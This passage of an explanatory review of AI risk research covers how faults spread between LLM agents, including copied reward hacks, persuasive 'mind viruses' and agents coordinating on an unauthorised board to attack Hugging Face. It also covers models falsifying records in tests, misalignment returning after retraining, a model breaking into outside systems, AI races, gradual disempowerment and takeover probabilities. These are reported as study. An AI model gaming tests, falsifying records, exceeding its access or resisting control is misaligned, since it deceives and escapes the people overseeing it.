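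The 44 percent figure has the same gap, and an agent with several cheating neighbours might have copied any of them. Many cheats in the networks had another cause. In the first round after the planted cheat, only six agents in each network could have seen it, but about 21 of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted cheated. Seeing honest neighbours fail may explain some of this. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. The rise from 11 to 30 percent, about 1.4-fold per round, is therefore not an estimate of R either.

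To measure R, researchers would need to plant one cheating agent among honest ones, record which agents read its work, and count how many more agents cheat than in an identical network without the planted cheater. They would then need to repeat the count for the agents that started cheating, because a fault that spreads once may not spread again. The result would apply to a real company only if the test agents had the same contacts and checks as the company's own.

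In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a formula for how a fault spreads through a population of similar agents: R = d × q. Here d is the number of agents an affected agent passes its work to before it recovers or someone isolates it, and q is the chance that each of them adopts the fault.

Wu and colleagues' experiment measured only part of q. Four models took a prohibited action in 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 percent of cases where they inherited a half-finished job already heading towards one. Wu and colleagues warn that these rates do not give R, because they leave out how often agents make contact and whether the harm spreads further.

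Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, come closer to an actual estimate. They trained small models until they learned to trick the automatic tests, then showed the resulting code to other models as examples. Suppose a small share x of the code that passes the tests contains such a hack, and the next agent sees k examples. The chance that one of them is a hack is about kx. If the agent copies a hack it has seen with probability θ, and otherwise writes a genuine solution that passes with probability u, the share of hacks among the next round of passing code is about kxθ/u. Hence

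R = kθ/u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is about 0.6 on easy tasks, where u = 0.8, but 2.5 on hard tasks, where u = 0.2, because hard tasks have fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks. The experiments followed this pattern. Across all tasks, hacks generally became rarer as agents passed code along. On hard tasks, when comments in the code justified the hack, the estimate of R for Gemini 3.1 Pro was above 1 and the hacks multiplied. A separate AI reviewer blocked most of them but also rejected some genuine solutions. Hu and colleagues show mathematically that such a reviewer can bring R below 1.

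This is the best evidence so far that a fault can keep spreading between agents after its original source is gone. It comes from a laboratory where the researchers chose k, the number of examples each agent saw, and k directly affects R.

### Whether the spread would last

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that persuade an agent to adopt them and pass them on. If each meeting infects a new agent with probability p, an infected agent must meet more than 1/p others for the idea to spread. In one set of tests, agents that had saved the idea in the file defining their identity infected a new agent in 55 percent of meetings, so two new meetings each would have been enough. But the ideas often weakened as agents retold them. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the idea.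 Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful.

Even without warnings, an outbreak can run short of agents to infect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an experiment in which R fell below 1 as the number of uninfected agents shrank, as it does in an epidemic. Unlike recovered patients, however, recovered agents are not necessarily immune. Resetting an agent removes the fault, but the agent can catch it again from a shared file. A company that starts thousands of agents a day also keeps adding to the number that can be infected. To end an outbreak, it would have to clean the shared files as well as reset the agents.

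Something similar may already have happened outside the laboratory. Wu and colleagues cite an independent investigation of OpenAI agents that started on separate tasks but coordinated through an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This would be transmission only if the agents learned of the board from one another, and they may instead have found it independently or through something in their instructions.

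### Faults that correction removed

Newer models often do better in the same test. Hu and colleagues found that, given ten examples of hacked code from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the hack in 85 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 17 percent. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and its newer models were less reckless in simulations of the hacking exercise that went wrong.

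Progress is uneven, however. In one scenario from the study by Lynch and colleagues, a company founder wants an agent's help in hiding a payment to himself. Claude Opus 4.5 falsified records in 2 of 20 runs. The number rose to 8 with Opus 4.6, then fell to 3 with Opus 4.7 and 1 with Opus 4.8. DeepSeek V4 falsified records in all 20 runs.

Retraining can remove a known fault quickly. Wang and colleagues trained a model on about 200 harmless examples and eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design the retraining. The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of failure tested, including deception and flattery. These results are evidence against the idea that faults in today's models are hard to remove, and they suggest that AI could speed up correction as well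 as the spread of faults.

These studies do not show that the faults stay away. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through the extensive further training on other tasks that a commercial model would normally go through. After some methods of removing emergent misalignment, a model passes the standard test but becomes misaligned again when a prompt resembles the data that caused the fault. The researchers also knew which fault they were looking for and had a test for it. A developer would have neither advantage with a fault that nobody had noticed, and the fault would be even harder to find if the model were helping to grade the tests.

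## Competition and dependence as loops in society

Retraining can remove a fault from a model, but a harmful process might not depend on a faulty model. Even if every AI system did what its user asked, stayed on its developer's computers and accepted being switched off, companies and governments might still adopt AI faster than they wanted to because their rivals were adopting it. They might later find that they could not manage without it.

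### Two firms that both lose by automating

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that can replace workers with cheaper AI. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces a worker, every firm in the market loses some revenue. That firm keeps the whole saving but bears only its share of the lost revenue.

Suppose two firms split a market equally. Replacing a worker saves $30,000 a year and takes $40,000 of spending out of the market, half of it from each firm. A firm therefore gains $10,000 for each worker it replaces, and its rival loses $20,000. The table shows the change in each firm's yearly profit, per worker, when each firm replaces all or none of its workers.

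| | Firm B keeps its workers | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps its workers | A: $0, B: $0 | A: −$20,000, B: +$10,000 |
| Firm A automates | A: +$10,000, B: −$20,000 | A: −$10,000, B: −$10,000 |

Firm A earns $10,000 more by automating, whatever firm B does, and the same is true for B. So both automate, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Foresight doesn't prevent it, because each firm would make the same choice even if it knew exactly how the year would end.

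More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the whole $40,000 loss, whereas each of ten equal firms would bear only $4,000 of it.

The dilemma takes this severe form only if the lost spending exceeds the saving. In one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's examples, AI does a job for 30 percent of the wage, and the market loses spending worth 35 percent of it. The saving is 70 percent of the wage, twice the loss, so the owners gain from some automation. Because some tasks are harder to automate than others, the owners as a group do best with only partial automation, but firms in a very competitive market automate twice that much.

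### When rivals can hold back

If the two firms chose only once, an agreement to keep their workers would be worthless, because each would gain by breaking it. But the agreement could hold if they choose again every year and can see what the other did. Each would keep its workers as long as the other does, and automate permanently if the other breaks the agreement. The threat is credible because each firm would otherwise prefer to automate.

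A firm that cheats gains $10,000 in the first year and loses $10,000 in every later year. Let δ be the value it places on a dollar of next year's profit compared with a dollar now. Cheating does not pay if δ is at least 0.5. If the other firm takes m years to notice, the condition becomes

δ^m ≥ 0.5.

With a delay of four years, δ has to be at least 0.84. A government could also impose a tax of $20,000 per replaced worker, equal to the loss that falls on the rival, which would turn the $10,000 gain from automating into a $10,000 loss.

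AI developers have an extra reason to slow down, because a disaster could ruin all of them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

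Suppose profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both firms raced and by 5 percent if both held back to keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, holding back is more profitable for the pair only when that risk is above 5 percent a year. At 4 percent, both would profit more by racing, even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be about a third. This calculation counts only the firms' own lost profits, so firms that also cared about harm to other people would hold back at lower risks.

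Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low enough, and holding back is the only one when it is high enough. In between, both are stable because each firm does what it expects the other to do. A firm that slows down alone loses profit while the leader keeps the risk high. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm that hides its best models can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

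Voluntary agreements have the best chance in the middle case, because there a firm's statements about its plans can change what its rival does. When Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down, leaders of rival companies voiced support, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Their statements could change what the companies do if developers are in the middle case, but not if they are in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

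### Whether racing spreads

A prisoner's dilemma can trap firms without being self-perpetuating. In the layoff example, firm A automates regardless of what firm B does, so B's decision does not cause A's. Both firms respond to the outside pressure of cheap AI. A race spreads only if one competitor's choice to race makes another more likely to do the same.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for this effect in people. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race.

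Neither of the study's two preregistered hypotheses was supported. People chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the opponent's last move best predicted a player's choice. If that move was unsafe, the odds that the player would also choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high. The evidence that falling behind had the same effect was weaker, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

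An odds ratio of 1.8 indicates fairly weak contagion. A player who would choose unsafe development half the time after a safe move would choose it about 65 percent of the time after an unsafe one. Each unsafe choice therefore leads to only about 0.15 more unsafe choices, on average, in the next round. About seven rivals would have to watch and react in this way to bring the reproduction ratio, R, above 1.

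Racing can also spread without anyone changing their mind. A firm that keeps its workers while its rival automates loses $20,000 per worker and may go out of business, leaving the market to firms that automated.

### How dependence could feed itself

Once companies and governments have adopted AI, they may be unable to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems depend on people's work. Employees can quit, taxpayers can protest and soldiers can refuse orders, so those in power have practical reasons to keep them content. If AI does the work, those reasons disappear, and people have less leverage to back up their votes and purchases.

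The three systems also affect one another. Suppose insurers in one country replace most of their claims staff with AI, and banks and retailers replace most of their staff too. Wages shrink as a share of national income, while AI companies' profits grow. The government used to raise $60 of every $100 in tax from wages. Now it raises $30, and AI companies pay most of the rest.

Ministers therefore have more reason to listen to these companies and less reason to fear a strike. They drop a rule that a person must review every rejected insurance claim, and start using AI to draft laws and answer complaints. The companies can also afford to fund much of what people read and watch, and AI produces most of it. People who get their news and advice from AI come to see human claims officers as slow and unreliable. Few voters ask for the old rule back, and fewer people each year know how to review a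 claim. Insurers then find it easier to replace their remaining staff, which cuts wages again.

Nobody in this example has to intend the result, and no AI system disobeys anyone. But the loop does not necessarily grow. Suppose every 10 points of economic influence people lose leads to a loss of 8 points of political influence, every 10 points of political influence lost leads to a loss of 9 points of cultural influence, and every 10 points of cultural influence lost leads to a further loss of 7 points of economic influence. One trip round the loop then turns an economic loss of 10 points into a further loss of about 5, because 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5. The economic losses level off at a total of about 20 points, like a cascade with R at 0.5. If each loss were instead 1.1 times the loss that caused it, every trip would produce a loss 1.33 times as large as the one before.

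Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that the links exist but do not estimate their strength. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically describes one small part of the loop, in which a person loses control by relying on an AI adviser. Nobody has yet measured the strength of the whole loop in a real society.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk also separates sudden catastrophes from slow ones. The decisive hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* concerns an abrupt event, usually caused by a system far more intelligent than people. It normally relies on the assumptions that such a system could have almost any goal and that most goals would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.

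The accumulative hypothesis does not require a system that powerful. It assumes that the economy, politics and the military are so closely connected that damage to one spreads to the others, and that society recovers more slowly than the damage builds up. Eventually society collapses from a shock it could once have survived. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 6 a year and regains 4. After 25 years it has 50 left. It could have survived a shock that removes 60 points at the start, but now the same shock causes a collapse.

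Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hacked household devices attack power grids. Some of these harms could sustain themselves. For example, a government might respond to protests against surveillance with more surveillance, which provokes more protests. Others could be separate problems that happen to weaken the same society.

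Gradual disempowerment differs from both hypotheses because it needs neither a takeover nor a final shock. Many of its steps could look like improvements at the time, which makes it harder to say when anyone should have stopped. The insurer's customers, for example, might get faster decisions and lower prices.

### Systemic and self-perpetuating at once

These loops have features of both systemic and self-perpetuating risk. The harm spreads through connections between firms, governments and media, as a systemic failure does, and it may also create the conditions for its own growth. Kulveit and colleagues class the danger as systemic and use the phrase "systemic existential risks" in their subtitle. The developer of the biased hiring model could stop the wrongful rejections by correcting the model, but these loops have no single fault to repair. A perfectly accurate claims system would weaken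 people's influence at least as much as a faulty one.

The three tests give mixed results. The first test is whether the process sustains itself. A race between developers can pass if each races because the other does. The layoff trap fails because each firm would automate even if the others did not. Dependence passes only if the links in the loop are strong enough.

On the second test, the layoff trap resembles a fire sale, since it destroys the consumer spending that firms depend on. A developers' race can renew itself for as long as better models bring in revenue and investment. Dependence can also renew itself, because employers need AI more when fewer people learn a job. That process would eventually stop, but only once people had lost the influence that the loop puts at risk.

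Dependence comes closest to passing the third test, which is whether the process weakens whatever would stop it. It reduces the influence of workers, voters and officials, the people who would have to reverse it. Competition weakens governments less directly, because each fears that strict rules will let another country take the lead.

### Evidence from companies and conversations

The evidence on adoption shows that firms are replacing people with AI, but it gives little indication of whether this replacement leads to more of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and said AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary. Technology companies laid off over 100,000 people in 2025 and cited AI as a main reason in more than half of the cases. About 80 percent of US workers have jobs that include tasks a language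 model could take over. But companies have an incentive to present ordinary cost-cutting as progress with AI, and a job may survive even if a language model can do some of its tasks. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has risen steeply, which is a more direct sign of growing reliance, though only at one company.

Control of advanced AI is also concentrated. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes leading AI research in the United States as controlled by seven large technology companies and a handful of others, with close ties to investors and government. This describes the industry but does not measure market share. Concentration leaves customers with fewer alternatives and gives the remaining suppliers more political weight, but a few large firms should also find it easier to agree on restraint than many small ones.

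Another study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), looked for loss of influence in individual conversations. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how far each conversation might distort a user's view of reality, and checked the ratings against people's judgments. In a severe case, Claude would confirm without caveats that a user had the rare disease they feared. The paper connects such cases to the larger argument by reasoning that if teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values, and still outcompete people working alone, then more and more important work will depart from those values. The study did not test whether this is happening in the economy.

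### Evidence from groups of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents show that a group can do badly even when each agent is trying to serve its own user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent serve everyone. The experiments used five leading models and 77 scenarios in which users had to share something scarce.

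In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget that was too small to run all of their overnight jobs, so someone had to decide which jobs mattered most. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they could not. In larger teams, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, so the group sometimes benefited from behaviour that its members would resent.

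These failures did not sustain themselves, and simple changes fixed many of them. In a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents had to book urgent patients in time and find new slots for the patients they displaced. They did both in about 70 percent of cases. Clearer instructions raised this to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for a single agent without those instructions. In the budget setting, adding a lead agent improved the results at every team size. But a lead agent concentrates decisions in one system, so this fix could increase dependence.

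In a traffic simulation, AI agents fell into a failure that was harder to escape. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents avoided the nearly empty road and crowded onto the other. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not get stuck. The agents' similarity caused the problem, and a mixed population did better on average. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents took 80 minutes and the people 44.

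### Past automation left people in charge

Machines have replaced workers for more than two centuries, but people still run the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has largely corrected itself, because automation also created new kinds of work. They add that this correction has weakened over the past four decades, as displacement has intensified and new work has not always kept pace.

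Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced particular skills, so people could move to tasks the machines could not do, whereas AI might do the new tasks as well. This is a good reason not to rely on the historical record, but it assumes AI that can replace people in nearly every kind of work, and current systems still did poorly when researchers gave them whole research projects. Bales similarly argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and considers the case for expecting such AI speculative.

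### Voters and states could reverse course

Jedlička's main objection is that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs or status tend to resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike to demand limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may organise better than the loom-breakers did. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so people could lose influence in one place and keep it in another.

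In the loop calculation, resistance could be enough to stop the process. If each trip round the loop makes the loss 1.33 times as large, but resistance undoes 40 percent of every new loss, the multiplier falls to about 0.8 and the process dies out. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people may not be able to resist for long. A firm or country that holds back loses ground to those that don't, and a government with automated security forces doesn't have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

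Some of Jedlička's own evidence suggests that resistance to AI may fail. The loom-breakers had little lasting effect. Jedlička also expects a large group of people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it, and notes that early choices of technology can be hard to undo, as with the width of railway tracks. The disagreement is largely about timing. Resistance has its best chance while employers and governments still need people, so the loop is most dangerous if its harms become obvious only after they no longer do. *Gradual disempowerment*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also studies risks from AI, raises the possibility that AI will help people solve the problem.

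### The account is hard to prove wrong

Almost anything that happens in the next few years could fit the theory of gradual disempowerment, so the theory cannot serve as a warning. For example, rising living standards may mean that people are growing comfortable as they lose influence, and a successful protest may be only a temporary victory.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. That would show whether AI is replacing people, but not whether people are losing control as a result. A better test would be whether governments respond less to voters as they rely more on revenue from AI. Oil offers a rough comparison. Norway has earned enormous sums from it for decades and remains a democracy, so a state can depend on one rich industry and still answer to its citizens.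 But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still needed its people to work.

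## From self-perpetuating to existential

AI research, self-replication, hidden faults and growing dependence could each keep themselves going under some conditions. To threaten humanity's whole future, such a process would also have to damage something people cannot do without, and the damage would have to be permanent. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. A harmful, self-perpetuating process starts.
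2. Nobody stops it early.
3. It reaches something that human survival or self-government depends on, such as the food supply or control of the armed forces.
4. Nobody can undo the result.

Self-perpetuation supports premise 2, because the process grows and defences weaken while people decide what to do. It also supports premise 4. Engineers can rebuild a power grid after an earthquake because the ground has stopped shaking. If AI agents had taken the grid down and were still active, they could attack each section as engineers repaired it.

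Premise 3 needs separate support because a harm can perpetuate itself without being existential. In 2008 a computer worm called Conficker began copying itself between Windows machines. It infected millions of them, blocked access to security companies' websites, and was still turning up on old computers more than ten years later, but no country lost its food supply or its government as a result. Cane toads, which Australian scientists released in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar cane, have spread across much of northern Australia, and their poison kills many of the animals that try to eat them. They have severely harmed some native species but have not threatened people's control of the country.

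Persistence can help a process reach something vital by giving it more attempts. If an AI system had a 1 percent chance of getting into a country's water supply each time it tried, it would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent tries. But if the pumps had no connection to any network, a hundred tries would be no more likely to succeed than one. The tries are also unlikely to be independent, since a defence that blocks the first will probably block most of the others.

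### Three kinds of permanent loss

How far a self-perpetuating process must go to become existential depends on which catastrophe the argument predicts. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which survivors can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all real influence over the future. They deliberately give no probabilities.

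Extinction is the hardest of these outcomes to argue for. People live in very different places and depend on technology to very different degrees, so a blackout that ruined a large city might barely affect a remote farming village. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain how the process would kill the villagers too, while someone who predicts irreversible collapse can assume the villagers survive but has to explain why their descendants would never rebuild.

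Permanent disempowerment could come about gradually, without a disaster. Anyone making this case has to show that people would lose every realistic way of regaining influence. People who use AI for a great many tasks are not permanently disempowered if they can still replace it or change its goals.

Sienicki and Sienicki also set out what to examine when an AI system might cause a catastrophe by acting on its own:

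- **Capability:** whether it has the skills that the harm requires, which may be quite narrow.
- **Autonomy:** whether it can take a series of actions without approval for each one.
- **Access:** whether it can affect the world through software, accounts or people who act on its output.
- **Persistence:** whether its activity continues over time, for instance through stored memory or scheduled tasks.
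- **Strategic competence:** whether it can anticipate how people will respond and change its plans.
- **Weak safeguards:** whether monitoring, restrictions and intervention would fail to stop it.

A catastrophe need not involve all six. One brief action could do lasting damage, and a person could misuse a system that has almost no autonomy. Still, the list helps show how far an incident was from a catastrophe. When Claude Mythos 5 broke into outside systems during a security exercise, it had the skill, the autonomy and, by accident, the access. But its activity ended with the exercise, and it never controlled anything that people's survival depends on.

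Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path. For example, they treat recursive self-improvement as something that could make a catastrophe more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

### Apollo Research's scale of lost control

In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) examined how far published scenarios of people losing control of AI go. Their organisation, Apollo Research, studies this risk. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 such scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then sorted loss of control into three degrees.

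| Degree | Meaning | Estimated damage | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult but possible to contain | Between the other two | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, and permanent | About $550 trillion | 4 |

One example of deviation is an AI system that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline despite the AI's resistance, but recovery takes a long time. All four strict scenarios end in human extinction.

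The lower boundary, $1.4 billion, comes from a US government threshold for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation. The upper boundary, $550 trillion, is only illustrative, because Stix and colleagues found no accepted figure for an existential catastrophe. It is almost 400,000 times the lower one, so a scenario can be far worse than any AI accident so far and still be nowhere near existential.

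Stix and colleagues placed the scenarios on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity covers how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence covers how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. They compare interrupting it to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones up again. Persistence bears on premise 2, while repairing the damage already done falls under premise 4.

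The graph has a serious limitation because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, which gives every scenario the same score for severity as for persistence. The graph therefore can't show that a worm is very hard to remove but does modest damage, which would make it a self-perpetuating risk but not an existential one. Stix and colleagues also left out disempowerment because it was too uncertain to estimate in dollars.

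They suggest two reasons why so few scenarios reach the strict degree. Extinction may be hard to describe in detail because it involves so many unknowns, or there may be few ways to cause it. We can't tell which is right from the count, because it includes only scenarios that researchers have managed to describe. For the same reason, we can learn little from it about what is likely to happen.

### Multiplying the probabilities

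One way to judge the four-premise argument is to estimate each premise and multiply. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier premises are true:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Suppose a harmful self-perpetuating process has a 60 percent chance of starting. If it starts, there is a 40 percent chance that nobody stops it early. If nobody does, there is a 20 percent chance that it reaches something vital, and if it does, there is a 50 percent chance that the result is permanent. The chance of an existential catastrophe is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.024, or 2.4 percent.

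Estimating each premise separately and multiplying the results can easily give the wrong overall probability. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of the four premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, and all four hold 41 percent of the time. If it is easy, each has a 20 percent chance, and all four hold only 0.16 percent of the time. The overall probability is the average of these, about 21 percent. Someone who gave each premise its average chance of 50 percent and multiplied would get 6 percent, because they ignored that AI is more likely to be hard to control if premise 1 is true. Premise 2 then has a 68 percent chance, and each later premise has a higher chance still if the ones before it are true.

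Multiplying also gives the probability of only one path. If four processes each had a 2.4 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and were independent, the probability that at least one did would be 9.3 percent. If all four depended on the same weakness, so that either all or none ended in catastrophe, the probability would still be 2.4 percent.

AI could also cause a permanent loss without first causing a civilisation-scale catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki add the chance of this to the chance of a permanent loss that follows such a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening and a 20 percent chance of then leading to a permanent loss, that route contributes 1 percent. If gradual disempowerment has a 2 percent chance of causing a permanent loss, the total is 3 percent, and an analyst who considered only sudden disasters would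 miss two-thirds of it.

Finally, the overall probability can depend on how many steps the argument is divided into. Suppose someone thinks a premise is 50 percent likely, then breaks it into three smaller steps and cautiously gives each one 70 percent. The product is 34 percent, although the premise is the same.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The calculation covers the period up to 2070, and he estimated the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones were true.

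| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
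| This grows until people have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show which steps matter most. Someone who is certain of the first two premises and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets an overall risk of about 10 percent. Someone who keeps all his numbers but gives only a 5 percent chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into humanity's permanent loss of power gets 0.6 percent. Different estimates for that step could explain most of the disagreement between people who have thought carefully about the subject.

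### What AI researchers estimate

The most widely cited survey drew responses from 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question was about the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4 percent for a version of the question about the next 100 years.

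Survey results can depend more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports that, before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

The 2023 survey may have had a milder form of the same problem. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one who declined, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He objected that many questions assumed the point of view of people who already believed in an existential threat.

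The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries answered the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that existential risk was not their main worry. This doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because a researcher could put the risk of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

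*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is an opinion about policy, which someone could hold with almost any estimate of the risk.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers the views of 111 national security experts. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent thought the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was already at or above the most they would accept to keep pursuing US leadership in AI. That 61 percent would include both an expert who sees a 2 percent risk and would accept 1 percent, and one who sees a 50 percent risk and would accept 40 percent.

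Forecasting specialists have given lower figures. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records on shorter-term questions gave a median probability of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among subject experts was 3 percent. The groups had months to exchange arguments, but their estimates remained almost as far apart as at the start.

### Christiano's warning

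Paul Christiano helped develop the standard method of training AI models on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. In a lecture in Toronto that November, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called it "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

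Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, as people are now, and that nobody could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after such a takeover. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, a remark Gibbs (2026) also reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

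About a week later, Christiano said the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. A steady risk of 10 percent a year comes to about 27 percent over three years. The coin-flip estimate is higher because it assumes full-speed development and Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

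This forecast is more about disempowerment than extinction, and it assumes that AI systems come to control what people depend on. Christiano's reasons mostly concern how fast AI is improving, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. Those results are good evidence of capability, but they don't show how a system that can prove theorems would take control of an army.

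### How much the numbers count as evidence

Figures like these are often called p(doom), meaning the probability that AI ends in disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists individual estimates ranging from 10–20 percent (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks) to 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It warns that many of them have no time limit and rest on different definitions of doom and different assumptions about how AI will develop.

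How the risk is defined can double the estimate. Christiano's figure on the list, 46 percent, is his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, for whatever reason, within ten years of building powerful AI. At the time, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes a more basic objection. Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent, a figure that sounded scientific but had no data behind it. A weather forecaster who predicts a 10 percent chance of rain on a hundred days can later count how many were wet. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to record it.

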